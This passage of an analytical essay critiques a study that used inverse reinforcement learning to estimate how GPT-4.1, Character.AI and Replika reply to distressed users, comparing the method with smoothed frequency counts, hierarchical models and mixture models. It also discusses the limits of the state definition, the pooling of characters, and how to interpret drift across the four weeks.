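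Chu and colleagues also tried a neural network in place of the reward table. The fitting procedure did not converge, so they could not refit the network reliably on resampled data, and the network's top reply was correct in at most four of the five states. They attribute this to the network having too many parameters for five states and about 500 conversations per platform. The corpus contains only 531 conversations across all three platforms, which strengthens their explanation. A table of 35 numbers can already represent every possible reward in this setting, so a network could only make the fitting harder.

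The older maximum entropy method did equally well by this measure, so the choice against it rested on theory. That method assumes that each action has one certain outcome. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with applying it to uncertain outcomes by imagining an agent that can reach a goal by a long, safe path or by a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. The older formula scores a whole trajectory by its reward plus the log-probability of the events along it, so a large enough reward can outweigh any odds against a good outcome. The method therefore treats the agent as if it could make a lucky outcome happen by accepting a lower score. Applied to a chatbot, it would treat the chatbot as having partial control over how users react.

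### Why the fit reproduces the counts

The shortcut in the two-state example holds for any number of states and replies. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the log follows the transition model, choosing R to make the log as probable as possible, with no penalty, is equivalent to the adjustment procedure described above.

The probability of a conversation is the product of the chatbot's probabilities of giving each reply and the users' probabilities of reacting as they did. The reward R does not affect the users' probabilities, so choosing R means maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over all logged turns. This sum has a separate part for each state. If the logs contain 100 turns in state D, 60 with questions and 40 with advice, the part for D is 60 log π(ask|D) + 40 log π(advise|D). It equals −69.3 when π(ask|D) is 0.5, −69.6 when it is 0.7, and its maximum of −67.3 when it is 0.6, the observed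 share of questions.

No policy can therefore make the conversation log more probable than the conditional frequencies do. If π is the table of those frequencies, the reward R = log π always produces π as the policy. So when every combination of state and action has its own free reward and there is no penalty, the fitted policy is the table of conditional frequencies, whatever the discount factor and transition model.

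This result was already known. Cao and colleagues' main theorem shows that, for any choice of V, any policy that gives every reply some probability is optimal for some reward. Setting V to 0 gives R = log π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states this special case as its first lemma and calls it the trivial optimum, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves it again. Many other rewards produce the same policy, which matters a great deal for interpreting R but does not affect π.

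When an analyst matches only a few averages, many policies fit, and the analyst uses the principle of maximum causal entropy to choose the most random of them. Ziebart and colleagues showed that this choice minimises the worst-case prediction loss among behaviours with the same averages. With a separate reward for each of the 35 combinations, the averages to match are the frequencies of all 35. Only one policy has those frequencies, so the principle does not affect which policy is chosen.

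A good fit also can't show that a chatbot pursues a reward, because a program that drew each reply at random from a fixed table, without accounting for what users would do next, would fit the model perfectly.

The equivalence is not always exact. If a reply never occurs in some state, its frequency there is zero, and the log of zero is minus infinity, so an unpenalised fit can approach that frequency but never reach it. Gleave and Toyer also warn that real logs don't follow the transition model exactly. An analyst who matches overall frequencies generated by that model, instead of maximising the probability of each logged reply, will therefore get a policy close to the conditional frequencies but not equal to them.

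In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, a γ below 1 also reduces the weight of later turns in the fit, multiplying turn t by γ to the power t, so the result is a weighted share. At γ = 0.95, the hundredth reply in a conversation would count for 0.6% as much as the first, and Replika's longest conversations would contribute little beyond their openings. Chu and colleagues don't include such a weighting in their list of settings. Their fitted policies also predict about as well as ordinary smoothed counts, which suggests that any weighting made little practical difference.

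### How this differs from behaviour cloning

Researchers in robotics call the direct approach behaviour cloning. The learner is trained on recorded decisions to predict the action from the situation. The simplest version is a table of conditional frequencies. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts behaviour cloning with IRL using a driving example. A behaviour cloner might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, while an IRL learner would look for a reward function that explains the driver's behaviour and then train a policy to do well under that reward function.

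IRL and behaviour cloning can make different predictions in new situations. Knowing that someone is rewarded for reaching the station quickly helps predict which way they will turn at an unfamiliar intersection, whereas knowing that they usually turn right at the old one does not. A five-state table already contains every state an analyst will ask about, so if the only goal is to estimate π(a|s), unpenalised IRL gives the same result as behaviour cloning but takes more steps.

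Some recent methods estimate the policy and the reward in separate stages. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* first estimates the policy with any standard classifier, then solves for a reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same and calls its first stage behaviour cloning. Both methods finish estimating the policy before they solve for a reward, so the reward can't improve the policy estimate.

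Chu and colleagues fit both together with a penalty, and there the reward can make a difference. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula that shows where it enters. They rewrite one form of IRL as the minimisation of this quantity, averaged over the data:

λ [V(s) + log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]² − log π(a|s)

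The last term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The expression in brackets is R, found by solving the equations for Q and π. The formula therefore combines behaviour cloning with a penalty on the squared reward, and setting λ to 0 leaves only the cloning term. Chu and colleagues' L2 penalty is similar, but Wulfmeier and colleagues weight each squared reward by how often its combination occurs.

Wulfmeier and colleagues found the penalty useful in their own experiments, where they fine-tuned language models of up to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as summarising news and solving school mathematics problems. IRL performed slightly better than plain imitation and produced more varied output. But their states were texts, which almost never repeat, so linking the value of one text to the value of the next can supply information that counts cannot. The link can add much less when the states are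 five categories that recur hundreds or thousands of times.

### What the penalty does

With all rewards at 0, every state has the same value and every reply is equally likely. In Chu and colleagues' setting, each of the seven replies then has a probability of 14.3%. The penalty pulls the estimates towards this uniform policy, but it outweighs the data only where data are scarce. Chu and colleagues report that with fewer than about 20 turns in a state, the method returns an estimate close to its "maximum-entropy prior", which barely changes from one resample to the next.

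The uniform policy describes every chatbot in the study poorly. In a state with almost no data, the method would estimate a probability of roughly 14% for both "other" and belief agreement, even though "other" makes up nearly half of all replies and belief agreement about 2%.

The penalty is also the only way users' reactions can affect the fitted policy. It applies to R, not to the probabilities themselves. If users' reactions already make questions look attractive, as in the two-state example, the model can predict many questions with a smaller reward, and so with a smaller penalty. Chu and colleagues call their estimator "transition-aware", which for the policy can refer only to this effect. In a rare state, this effect depends on a transition model estimated from a handful of turns for each reply.

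An analyst could test how much the transition model matters by refitting with γ = 0, which removes it altogether, and keeping the penalty. If the new policies predicted held-out conversations equally well, Q and V would have contributed nothing. Chu and colleagues' published comparisons don't include this test, though it would take little time, since all of their IRL fits took less than three hours on a single processor.

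### Agreement with the log

Before turning to held-out data, Chu and colleagues checked whether the fitted policy's most probable reply in each state was also the most frequent one in the log, and how often that reply remained the most probable across 1,000 resamples. The percentages below are for the resamples.

| State | GPT-4.1 | Character.AI | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| External distress | 99% | 64% | 91% |
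| Internal distress | 98% | 48%, differs from log | 88% |
| Help-seeking | 100% | 98% | 74% |
| Belief expression | 79% | 36%, differs from log | 47%, differs from log |
| Not vulnerable | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top replies match the log in all five states for GPT-4.1, three of five for Character.AI and four of five for Replika. Chu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the method works and becomes more reliable with more data.

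Agreement on the top reply is weak evidence because the model's parameters were chosen to fit the same log, and an unpenalised fit would agree in all fifteen cases by construction. The comparison also checks only which reply is most likely, not the probability of each reply. A model that gave questions 35% and advice 34% would pass in a state where the true figures were 80% and 5%.

The three disagreements are more informative because they show where the method did something other than count. With γ at 0, a penalty alone would shrink the gaps between replies without changing their order, so it can't explain the disagreements. The transition model probably changed the order of replies with similar frequencies, but we can't judge from the same log whether those changes were correct.

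The resampling percentages measure consistency, not accuracy. A method that ignored the data and always answered "other" would score 100% in every state. If a chatbot gave two replies 30% and 31% of the time, its estimated top reply could change often between resamples, even if both percentages were accurate to within a point. The low figures for Character.AI show that a single most likely reply is a poor description of its policy in those states.

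### Predicting conversations the model hasn't seen

A better test is to fit the model on some conversations and predict the replies in others. Chu and colleagues split the data by conversation, so turns from the same conversation never appeared in both the fitting and test sets. Each model assigned probabilities to the seven kinds of reply, given the user's current state.

They compared IRL with raw and smoothed conditional frequencies. Smoothing adds a small count to every reply before calculating the shares, so replies absent from the training data still get some probability. They scored each method by the average natural log of the probability it gave to the chatbot's actual reply, measured in nats. An advantage of 0.02 nats per turn means that a model gave the actual replies about 2% more probability on average, and an advantage of 1 nat means 2.7 times as much.

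| Platform | IRL minus smoothed frequencies (nats per turn) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.007 | −0.013 to −0.000 |
| Character.AI | −0.004 | −0.044 to +0.036 |
| Replika | +0.021 | −0.039 to +0.075 |

These differences are close to nothing, as the equivalence with conditional frequencies predicts. Chu and colleagues say the same: a model of this kind is built to match observed frequencies where data are plentiful. The only interval that doesn't extend to both sides of zero is the one for GPT-4.1, where IRL did slightly worse. A small loss is what one would expect if the penalty pulled estimates away from frequencies that thousands of turns had already determined well. (Telling a model the chatbot's previous reply helped far more than any choice between IRL and counting.)

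The case for IRL therefore depends on sparse states. Chu and colleagues give figures for one, belief expressions on Character.AI, which had the 32 training turns mentioned earlier. IRL beat raw frequencies there by 7.75 nats per turn. It beat smoothed frequencies by 1.12 nats per turn, which means it gave the actual replies about three times as much probability as smoothed frequencies did.

The comparison with raw frequencies isn't informative. Raw frequencies gave zero probability to 16 held-out replies, and the log of zero is minus infinity, so the size of the gap depends on the small number used in place of zero.

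The smoothed frequencies almost certainly did worse than guessing, which makes IRL's gain over them less impressive than it looks. Assigning each of the seven replies equal probability would score log(1/7), or −1.95 nats per turn. For the smoothed frequencies to match that, IRL would need a score of at least −0.83, which requires an average probability of about 44% for the reply that actually came. That is hard to believe in a state where IRL's own top reply survived only 36% of resamples.

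Weak smoothing would explain that. Chu and colleagues don't state how large an imaginary count they added, and the choice has a large effect with only 32 turns. If a reply never occurred in training, adding 1 to every category gives it a probability of 1/39, or 2.6%, and a score of −3.7 when it turns up. Adding 0.01 instead gives it a probability of 0.03% and a score of −8.1. Choosing the imaginary count by cross-validation within the training conversations could probably have closed much of the gap, and a nearly uniform estimate would have closed some of it without any data.

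Conversations that differ sharply from each other would produce the same pattern. On Character.AI, 32 turns from a few user-made characters may be of little use for predicting how another behaves. Cautious predictions do better in that situation, whichever method produces them.

### Calibration and interval width

Chu and colleagues report two further advantages, the first of which is better calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the replies it gives a 30% probability occur about 30% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual rates across groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities. On Replika's held-out conversations, it was 0.099 for IRL and 0.220 for the frequency baseline.

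An average error of 22 points is large for the platform with the most turns, probably because a few enormous conversations dominate the training set and largely determine its frequencies. Any method with less confident predictions would have had a smaller error. Chu and colleagues also don't specify whether the 0.220 error comes from the raw or the smoothed frequencies. If it comes from the raw ones, ordinary smoothing might account for much of the improvement.

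The second advantage is narrower confidence intervals. At a sample size of 45, which they describe as the smallest realistic size for their subgroups, IRL's intervals had an average width of 0.143, 16% narrower than the 0.171 for raw frequencies.

A narrow interval can still be centred on the wrong value. The penalty that makes IRL's estimates vary less also pulls them towards one in seven, and a bootstrap interval doesn't include the error from that pull. To avoid the extreme case, Chu and colleagues test a difference between subgroups only if both have at least 20 turns in the relevant state. Otherwise they would be comparing an estimate with a fixed prior.

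Smoothing narrows intervals in the same way. If an analyst adds one imaginary reply for every five real ones, divided among the seven categories in fixed proportions, only five sixths of each estimate depends on the sample, so the intervals shrink by about 17%. This matches the narrowing from IRL but doesn't require a reward, a discount factor or a transition model.

### Would a better statistical model do as well?

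The most natural alternative is a hierarchical model, which assumes that the reply shares in different states, users or platforms vary around a common average and estimates from the data how much they vary. The fewer turns a group has, the more the model moves that group's estimate from its own frequencies towards the average.

For these data, that has several advantages over the IRL penalty. The estimates move towards what the chatbot usually does, which is a better default than a probability of one in seven. The data determine how strong the pull is, whereas Chu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.01. The model can also include a level for each user or conversation, so that one very long Replika transcript isn't treated as hundreds of independent ones.

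Pulling estimates towards the chatbot's overall habits could also make them worse. Belief agreement, for example, is rare in general but much more common after a user expresses a belief, so the pull would make the estimate for that state too low. Letting the amount of pull differ between replies could reduce this problem, but would add parameters to estimate from the same small sample. IRL could also share information between states if the analyst built the reward from a few common features, such as one that applies to both kinds of distress. The fitted policy would then no longer automatically reproduce the counts, and the entropy principle would help determine it.

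Chu and colleagues did not compare IRL with a hierarchical model on held-out conversations, but they used a related one to recheck their main finding about GPT-4.1. They fit weekly trends to the raw reply frequencies, with a separate baseline for each user. This model also showed a decline in follow-up questions after external distress. The estimated trend after internal distress, where there were fewer turns, was also downward but not statistically significant.

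On this evidence, a well-chosen smoother or hierarchical model would probably estimate the response policy as well as IRL does, and more transparently. But IRL also estimates a reward, which these models don't. An analyst could combine that reward with a different transition model to predict how the chatbot would respond if its users behaved differently. Such predictions require the reward to be right, and a policy can fit the log even when the reward is wrong.

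## What a policy estimate leaves out

A better smoother or a hierarchical model would make the reply shares in each state more precise, but neither can recover information that isn't in the five states.

Suppose the woman whose dog died sends two distressed messages ten minutes apart. After the first, the chatbot asks what the dog was like. She has answered by the time she sends the second, so asking again would be odd. But both messages count as external distress, so the response policy gives the chatbot the same probability of asking a question after each.

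A state is *sufficient* if, given that state, nothing earlier in the conversation changes the reply probabilities: P(aₜ|sₜ, hₜ) = P(aₜ|sₜ) for every possible history hₜ. A language model computes each reply from its whole context, which includes the system prompt, the earlier messages and any stored memory. For a fixed model, that whole context is a sufficient state, but the category of the last message is not.

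With an insufficient state, π(a|s) is still well defined as an average over all the contexts that share a label, weighted by how often each one occurred in the log. Suppose a chatbot asks a question after 90% of users' first distressed messages and 30% of later ones. If the log contains equal numbers of each, the estimated probability of a question is 60%. If it contains three later messages for every first one, the estimate is 45%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

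Chu and colleagues tested whether the state is sufficient for predicting replies, but they acknowledge that they did not validate the Markov assumption about users' next messages.

### How much the previous reply helps

Chu and colleagues predicted each chatbot reply from the user's current category and the category of the chatbot's previous reply, and compared this with models that used only the user's current category. On held-out conversations, adding the previous reply's category improved prediction on every platform, by 0.20 to 0.50 nats per turn. The top prediction was also correct 5 to 18 percentage points more often.

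A gain of 0.20 nats means about 22% more probability for the actual reply, and 0.50 nats means about 65% more. The choice of state mattered at least ten times as much as the choice between IRL and smoothed counting. The true loss is probably larger, because the category of one earlier reply is a small part of the model's context.

It is tempting to conclude that each chatbot's replies depend on what it said before. They may, but the test can't establish it.

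### Two apps with the same log

An app might have two characters, each handling half of the conversations. One always answers distress with a question, and the other always answers with advice. The pooled policy is 50% questions and 50% advice, which describes neither character. An analyst who knows the previous reply can predict the next one perfectly, which raises accuracy from 50% to 100% and gains 0.69 nats. But the previous reply helps only because it identifies the character, since neither character uses the history.

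A second app has one character, which randomly chooses to ask questions or give advice in its first reply and keeps to that choice for the rest of the conversation. After the first reply, the conversation history determines which it does, but the two apps produce identical logs.

Economists met this problem in employment records, where people who worked in the past are more likely to work now. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. Under *true state dependence*, working changes a person's later chances of working, for example by raising the wage they can earn. Under *spurious state dependence*, people differ in lasting ways that the data omit, and past work is only a sign of those differences. A temporary job scheme has lasting effects only under true state dependence. Similarly, telling a chatbot to open every conversation with a question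 would change its later replies only if those replies depend on earlier ones (or on how users answered them).

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. If each person draws from an urn with a different, fixed mixture, past draws predict future ones without influencing them, as with the two characters. If each red ball drawn causes more red balls to be added, past draws influence future ones. If someone replaces some of the balls at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn, recent draws predict the next one better than old draws do. A conversation's topic may work like this, since it lasts for a while and then changes. In Heckman's data on married women, earlier employment affected current employment among those past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for lasting differences between women. Methods that handled those differences badly greatly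 overstated the effect.

Longer histories can help separate the explanations. Suppose there are two equally common characters, one that asks a question in 80% of its replies and one that does so in 20%. Compare them with a single chatbot that repeats its previous kind of reply 68% of the time. In both cases, half of all replies are questions and 68% of questions are followed by another, so the previous-reply test gives the same result. The probability that the next reply is a question differs between the two cases when the analyst also takes earlier replies into account.

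| Last three replies | Two fixed characters | One chatbot that tends to repeat itself |
|---|---|---|
| Question, question, advice | 68% | 32% |
| Advice, question, question | 68% | 68% |
| Question, question, question | 79% | 68% |

With fixed characters, only the number of earlier questions matters, while with the repeating chatbot, only the last reply matters. Lasting differences between conversations can make a kind of reply more likely to follow another of the same kind, but never less likely. If one question made another less likely, as in the example of the dog, fixed characters alone couldn't explain it. Chu and colleagues report how much the previous reply helped, but not which replies tended to follow which.

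Even complete histories don't always show which process produced them. For example, suppose each ball drawn from an urn is returned with another of the same colour. This produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as picking one urn at random from a suitable collection and drawing from it repeatedly without changing its contents.

An experiment could settle whether earlier replies affect later ones, and it is easier to run on a chatbot than on a worker. A researcher with access to the model can take a logged conversation, replace the chatbot's last question with advice, leave the user's message as it was, and sample the next reply many times. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes interventions of this kind. Altering a model's own earlier replies changed later outcomes, even after controlling for the length of the history, so true state dependence does occur in language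 models. The effect depended on which turn the researchers altered.

How much a model's earlier replies affect its later ones in ordinary conversation is less clear. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that, in real multi-turn conversations, models often perform about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. But another language model judged the quality of the replies, and equal quality doesn't guarantee an unchanged response policy. For example, two replies to a grieving user could seem equally good even if one asks a question and the other gives advice. It would be more informative to rewrite earlier replies in the companion transcripts and check whether the model's next replies change.

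### The 112 characters of Character.AI

The two-character example is closest to Character.AI, where users talk to characters that they or the platform created. Chu and colleagues count 112 characters but kept only 98 conversations, so the count presumably includes some transcripts they later removed. Either way, the typical character has about one conversation. The estimated policy spreads its probability over many kinds of reply, which they suggest is probably a result of pooling. The average could be spread out like this even if each character had a strong habit of its own.

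Pooling can also create a pattern that no character has. For example, distressed users might mostly choose the character that always asks questions over the one that always advises. If the asking character receives 90% of the distressed messages and 10% of the calm ones, the pooled policy asks a question 90% of the time after distress and 10% of the time otherwise. Neither character changes its behaviour when a user is distressed, but the pooled policy looks like a single chatbot that responds carefully to distress.

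The Character.AI transcripts have a milder version of the problem. When a user's message showed no vulnerability, advice was 46 percentage points more common in the group of conversations that was mostly coding help than in the group that was mostly personal disclosure. A single advice rate for that state therefore depends on how many of the donated chats were for coding help.

Chu and colleagues checked for differences between characters by measuring how much more the mix of replies varied between conversations than chance would produce under a common policy. Only one of the vulnerable states had enough data on all three platforms for this check. The excess variation was 0.31 for Character.AI, 0.25 for GPT-4.1 and 0.21 for Replika.

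They describe this as consistent with an effect of personas, which it is. But the variation for GPT-4.1 was still four fifths as large as on Character.AI, even though every participant in the GPT-4.1 study talked to the same model under the same system prompt. Differences between users, topics and stored histories can evidently produce much of the variation without personas. The remaining gap of 0.06 has no confidence interval. The check also can't isolate lasting differences, because conversations would differ by more than chance if a chatbot tended to repeat its first reply.

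Personas also cannot fully explain the previous-reply result. GPT-4.1 had no personas, and the previous reply still improved prediction by at least 0.20 nats per turn.

### What drift means for a fixed model

GPT-4.1 also asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the four weeks went on. This is puzzling at first, because a deployed model's weights don't change when people talk to it. If the weights, system prompt and sampling settings are all fixed, the probability of a given reply in a given full context c is fixed too. The policy for week w is an average over contexts:

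π_w(a|s) = Σ P(a|c) P_w(c|s)

P(a|c) is the model's behaviour, and P_w(c|s) is the share of turns in state s that had context c in week w. P(a|c) can't change, so a change in π_w must come from P_w(c|s). Messages with the same label must have arrived in a different mix of contexts in week four than in week one. In this sense, the five-state summary of the model's policy drifted, but the policy itself didn't.

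Stored history is an obvious possible explanation for the decline in questions, because only the first session began without it. By the fourth session, someone with conversations of average length had about 110 earlier turns on record, which should usually have fitted within the model's 32,000-token context window. The state used to estimate the policy doesn't include this history. Chu and colleagues interpret the decline as gradual disengagement, but a chatbot that can read what a user has already said would also have less to ask.

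Users may also have disclosed more. Participants in Hwang and colleagues' study rated how deeply they disclosed, using a seven-point scale. The average rating for the study chatbot was 0.96 points below the average for participants' own companions in the first week and 0.54 points below it by the fourth. If the chatbot tends to answer shallow disclosures with questions but deeper ones with comfort or referrals, its policy would shift while the labels stayed the same.

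A third possibility is that the mix of participants changed. Less engaged participants were more likely to withdraw, and if their short answers had prompted many questions, the average number of questions would fall when they left, even if no individual noticed a difference. The follow-up analysis with a separate baseline for each user makes this explanation less likely for external distress, where the decline remained.

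As a further check, Chu and colleagues held the shares of the five states at their first-week values, and the overall decline in questions barely changed. This rules out the explanation that users moved from states that draw many questions to states that draw few. But π(a|s) already holds the state fixed, so the check doesn't address changes within a state, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge.

We can infer a changed input from drift only if the weights, prompt and settings stayed the same, the labels meant the same thing each week, and the trend is larger than sampling noise. Hwang and colleagues name the model only as "gpt-4.1", an alias that OpenAI can point to a particular dated version. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists just one such version, from 14 April 2025, so the weights are unlikely to have changed during the study. Nothing in the description of the study suggests that the prompt or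 settings changed.

The inference doesn't require the same users throughout, because a different group of users is itself a change in the input, but showing that the chatbot began to treat the same person differently would mean comparing each user's earlier and later conversations. To find out whether memory was responsible, a researcher could regenerate the replies from week four without the stored sessions. If the questions reappeared, the stored sessions were suppressing them.

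### The system behind the log

This reasoning works for the GPT-4.1 study because researchers built the chatbot and published its settings. Outsiders don't have that information for Character.AI or Replika, so a change in either app's estimated policy could come from the users, stored memory, or a decision by the company.

A conversation log doesn't show which part of a deployed system produced a reply. Suppose a filter replaces one in twenty replies to distressed users with the number of a crisis line. The estimated policy for these users then includes 5% referrals, as it would if the model had written them.

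Sampling settings are less visible but can matter as much. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable words. If we simplify the choice between kinds of reply to a single draw, with a question at 60%, comfort at 30% and advice at 10%, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ at 0, the gap in effective reward between a question and advice doubles from 1.79 to 3.58. An analyst could mistake this for a much stronger preference, although the model and its training are the same.

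Even a length limit can affect how a reply is categorized. Chatbots often end a reply with a question, and if the 200-token limit in the GPT-4.1 study cut off that question, an annotator would see only the sympathy before it. The 150-word instruction probably made this uncommon, but an annotator couldn't tell from the logged text alone what the model would have written next.

Companies also change deployed systems without renaming them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 22 January 2026 the company updated the system prompt for the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, to make it more conversational. An analyst with logs from before and after that date might find a change in policy and look for its cause in the users. OpenAI announced this update, but if a company makes one silently, an outsider may have only the logs as evidence of it.

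A regulator who wants to know what users receive is right to measure the deployed system. But an estimate describes one configuration during one period, and it can't show which component to fix.

### Users as a changing environment

The transition model has fixed probabilities, which is reasonable for a road network, but people respond differently to a chatbot as they get used to it. On 16 of the 22 measures that Hwang and colleagues collected, participants' responses to the study chatbot first diverged from those to their own companions, then began to converge, typically from the third or fourth week. Someone who dismissed a question in week one might answer it at length in week four.

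Users may also react to the changes the analyst is trying to measure. If a chatbot asks fewer questions, its users may volunteer less, which gives it less to ask about. The chatbot and its users would then both contribute to the decline in questions, so attributing it wholly to either would be a mistake.

In their weekly analysis, Chu and colleagues estimated a separate transition model for each week. This lets users' reactions change between weeks, though each model still averages over dozens of people. Unstable transitions do little harm to the policy estimate because they affect it only through the penalty on rewards. They can distort the reward estimate more, because it depends directly on how the analyst expects users to react.

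### Richer states, hidden types and character names

The most direct remedy is to include more information in the state. Adding the previous reply increases the number of states from five to 35, the policy's free parameters from 30 to 210, and the transition model's from 140 to 980. The Character.AI data has 32 training turns for belief expressions, which would leave an average of fewer than five for each kind of previous reply. Adding the reply before that would increase the number of states to 245.

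Economists often summarize past choices more compactly. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) includes the last choice and the number of periods since the choice last changed. For a chatbot, the analyst could record how many questions it has asked in a row, up to three. This count would be enough to describe a chatbot that asks two questions and then gives advice, without a separate state for every possible sequence.

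Richer states of this kind don't solve the problem of pooled characters, because the previous reply is only a rough clue to which character is talking. With a mixture model, the analyst addresses the problem directly by assuming that each conversation belongs to one of a few hidden types, each with its own policy. Expectation-maximisation, a standard fitting procedure, starts with a guess at the policies and calculates how probable each type is for each conversation. It then refits the policies using those probabilities as weights, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

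Conversations are easy to classify only when they are long. Suppose two types are equally common, and one asks questions in 80% of its replies and the other in 20%, with both giving advice in the rest. Eight questions and two pieces of advice give odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the first type, but two questions and one piece of advice give only 4 to 1. Half of the Character.AI conversations have at most 32 turns, or about 16 replies. If a third of those replies followed vulnerable messages, as in the corpus overall, the analyst would have at most about five relevant ones.

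IRL researchers have built mixtures in which each type has its own reward. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) start by grouping similar demonstrations, and they prove that this starting point is near-optimal if the types behave differently enough. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) estimates the number of types from the data. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lets the active reward change over time according to a Markov chain, which might suit a conversation that moves from coding to a bereavement. If the reward can take any value for each state and reply, and there is no penalty, it adds nothing here either, because a mixture of plain reply tables would give the same policies.

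Some common simplifications also fit chatbots badly. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019) assumes, for ease of exposition, that the hidden type is independent of the observed states. On Character.AI, this would mean that distressed users were no more likely than anyone else to pick a comforting character. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) allows the type to be related to the starting state but not to affect how states change. This would mean that users react to a question the same way whether a therapist character or a pirate character asks it.

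The number of types is also a problem. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) points out that applied work in economics often uses only two or three. Three types might separate coding assistants from comforters and storytellers, but each type would still average over dozens of characters.

If the export recorded which character was speaking, the analyst wouldn't have to guess, but would need many more conversations with each character. Belief expressions make up 2.2% of users' messages, so collecting 20 for one character, the minimum that Chu and colleagues require for a comparison, would take about 900 messages. At Character.AI's average length, that is 28 conversations, and the present corpus has about one per character. A study of a few popular characters could reach that number, but it would describe only those characters, not the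 whole platform.

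## What the method found about GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika

When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice more often than the two companion apps did. Chu and colleagues estimate the gap at 25 percentage points for Character.AI and 30 for Replika. This is the largest and best-supported difference in how the three systems treated vulnerable users.

They refitted the policies on 500 resamples of each platform's conversations and subtracted one platform's probabilities from another's. An asterisk in the table below means that the middle 95% of the resampled differences excludes zero. Because each state involves many comparisons, some will pass that test by chance. Two asterisks mean that the difference exceeds 5 points and also passes the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which here limits the expected share of false findings to 5% of those reported.

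| Reply to internal distress | GPT-4.1 minus Character.AI | GPT-4.1 minus Replika | Character.AI minus Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, pushback or referral | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Relational caring | −2 | −8 | −6 |
| Functional support | +25** | +30** | +6 |
| Follow-up question | +9 | −13 | −22* |
| Emotional validation | −11** | −1 | +11* |
| Belief agreement | −5* | +2 | +7* |
| Other | −17* | −12 | +5 |

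(For the 17-point difference in "other", Chu and colleagues claim two asterisks in their text but print one in their table.)

Replika favours follow-up questions after both kinds of distress. The evidence that it asks more of them than the other systems is weaker. Its 22-point lead over Character.AI is not significant after the correction, and its 13-point lead over GPT-4.1 could easily be noise. GPT-4.1 and Replika can be compared on 28 combinations of vulnerable state and reply, and the interval for their difference excludes zero only for advice after internal distress. The accuracy of the advice label is unknown.

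Character.AI has no dominant reply to internal distress. It validates feelings and gives "other" replies more often than GPT-4.1 does. Chu and colleagues describe it as about as likely to offer nothing substantive as to engage. The lack of a dominant reply may be a result of pooling many characters.

The systems are more alike when users ask for help. All three respond mainly with advice, and no difference between them is statistically significant. When users express a belief, GPT-4.1 most often asks a question, but it also agrees several times as often as in any other state.

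### Products, people and settings

These gaps may not be due to the products alone, because paid weekly sessions with GPT-4.1 differ from private chats on a companion app. The 150-word limit on GPT-4.1's replies and the rule that each reply gets one label may also affect how often it appears to give advice.

The people differed less than the settings did, because everyone who talked to GPT-4.1 already used Replika or Character.AI. Mean depression scores, calculated by combining the group averages that Chu and colleagues publish, were about 9.5 for GPT-4.1 users, 10.2 for Character.AI users and 11.3 for Replika users, on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. Their ages differed more, with the oldest third of Replika users over 41 and the oldest third of Character.AI users over 33.

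Chu and colleagues don't report a comparison of how GPT-4.1 and a companion app replied to the same person, although some participants used both. Such a comparison would control for differences between people, but not for the difference between a paid session and a private chat.

Assigning people to chatbots would be better still. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers instructed one group to chat with Replika and asked for the transcripts only at the end, in case people wrote differently if they expected someone to read their messages. A similar trial with several chatbots would separate the effects of each chatbot from differences between the people who choose them.

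### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

Only the GPT-4.1 data contain planned conversations with the same people over several weeks. Chu and colleagues fitted a separate policy for each week, then a straight line through the four weekly probabilities of each reply. They repeated this on 1,000 resamples. The table gives the average weekly change in percentage points, with an asterisk where the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

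| Reply | After external distress | After internal distress |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | −6.5* | −8.3* |
| Boundary, pushback or referral | +0.4 | +3.7* |
| Relational caring | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| Functional support | +4.9 | +1.4 |
| Emotional validation | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Belief agreement | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Other | −0.1 | +0.6 |

From the first week to the fourth, follow-up questions fell by about 19 points after external distress and 25 points after internal distress. The figure for internal distress is very uncertain. When Chu and colleagues repeated the analysis with "other" divided into finer categories, they estimated that fall at 8.7 points a week, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 14.9, or about 11 to 45 points over the three weeks.

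The three significant results are also close to the threshold. The corrected p-value is 0.035 for questions after internal distress and 0.047 for the other two. Chu and colleagues calculated each uncorrected p-value by doubling the share of resampled slopes on whichever side of zero had fewer, then corrected across all 35 combinations of state and reply. A corrected value of 0.047 implies that only two of the 1,000 slopes fell on that side for each result. If three had done so for either result, both corrected p-values would have been about 0.053, so a different set of random resamples could have made both results non-significant.

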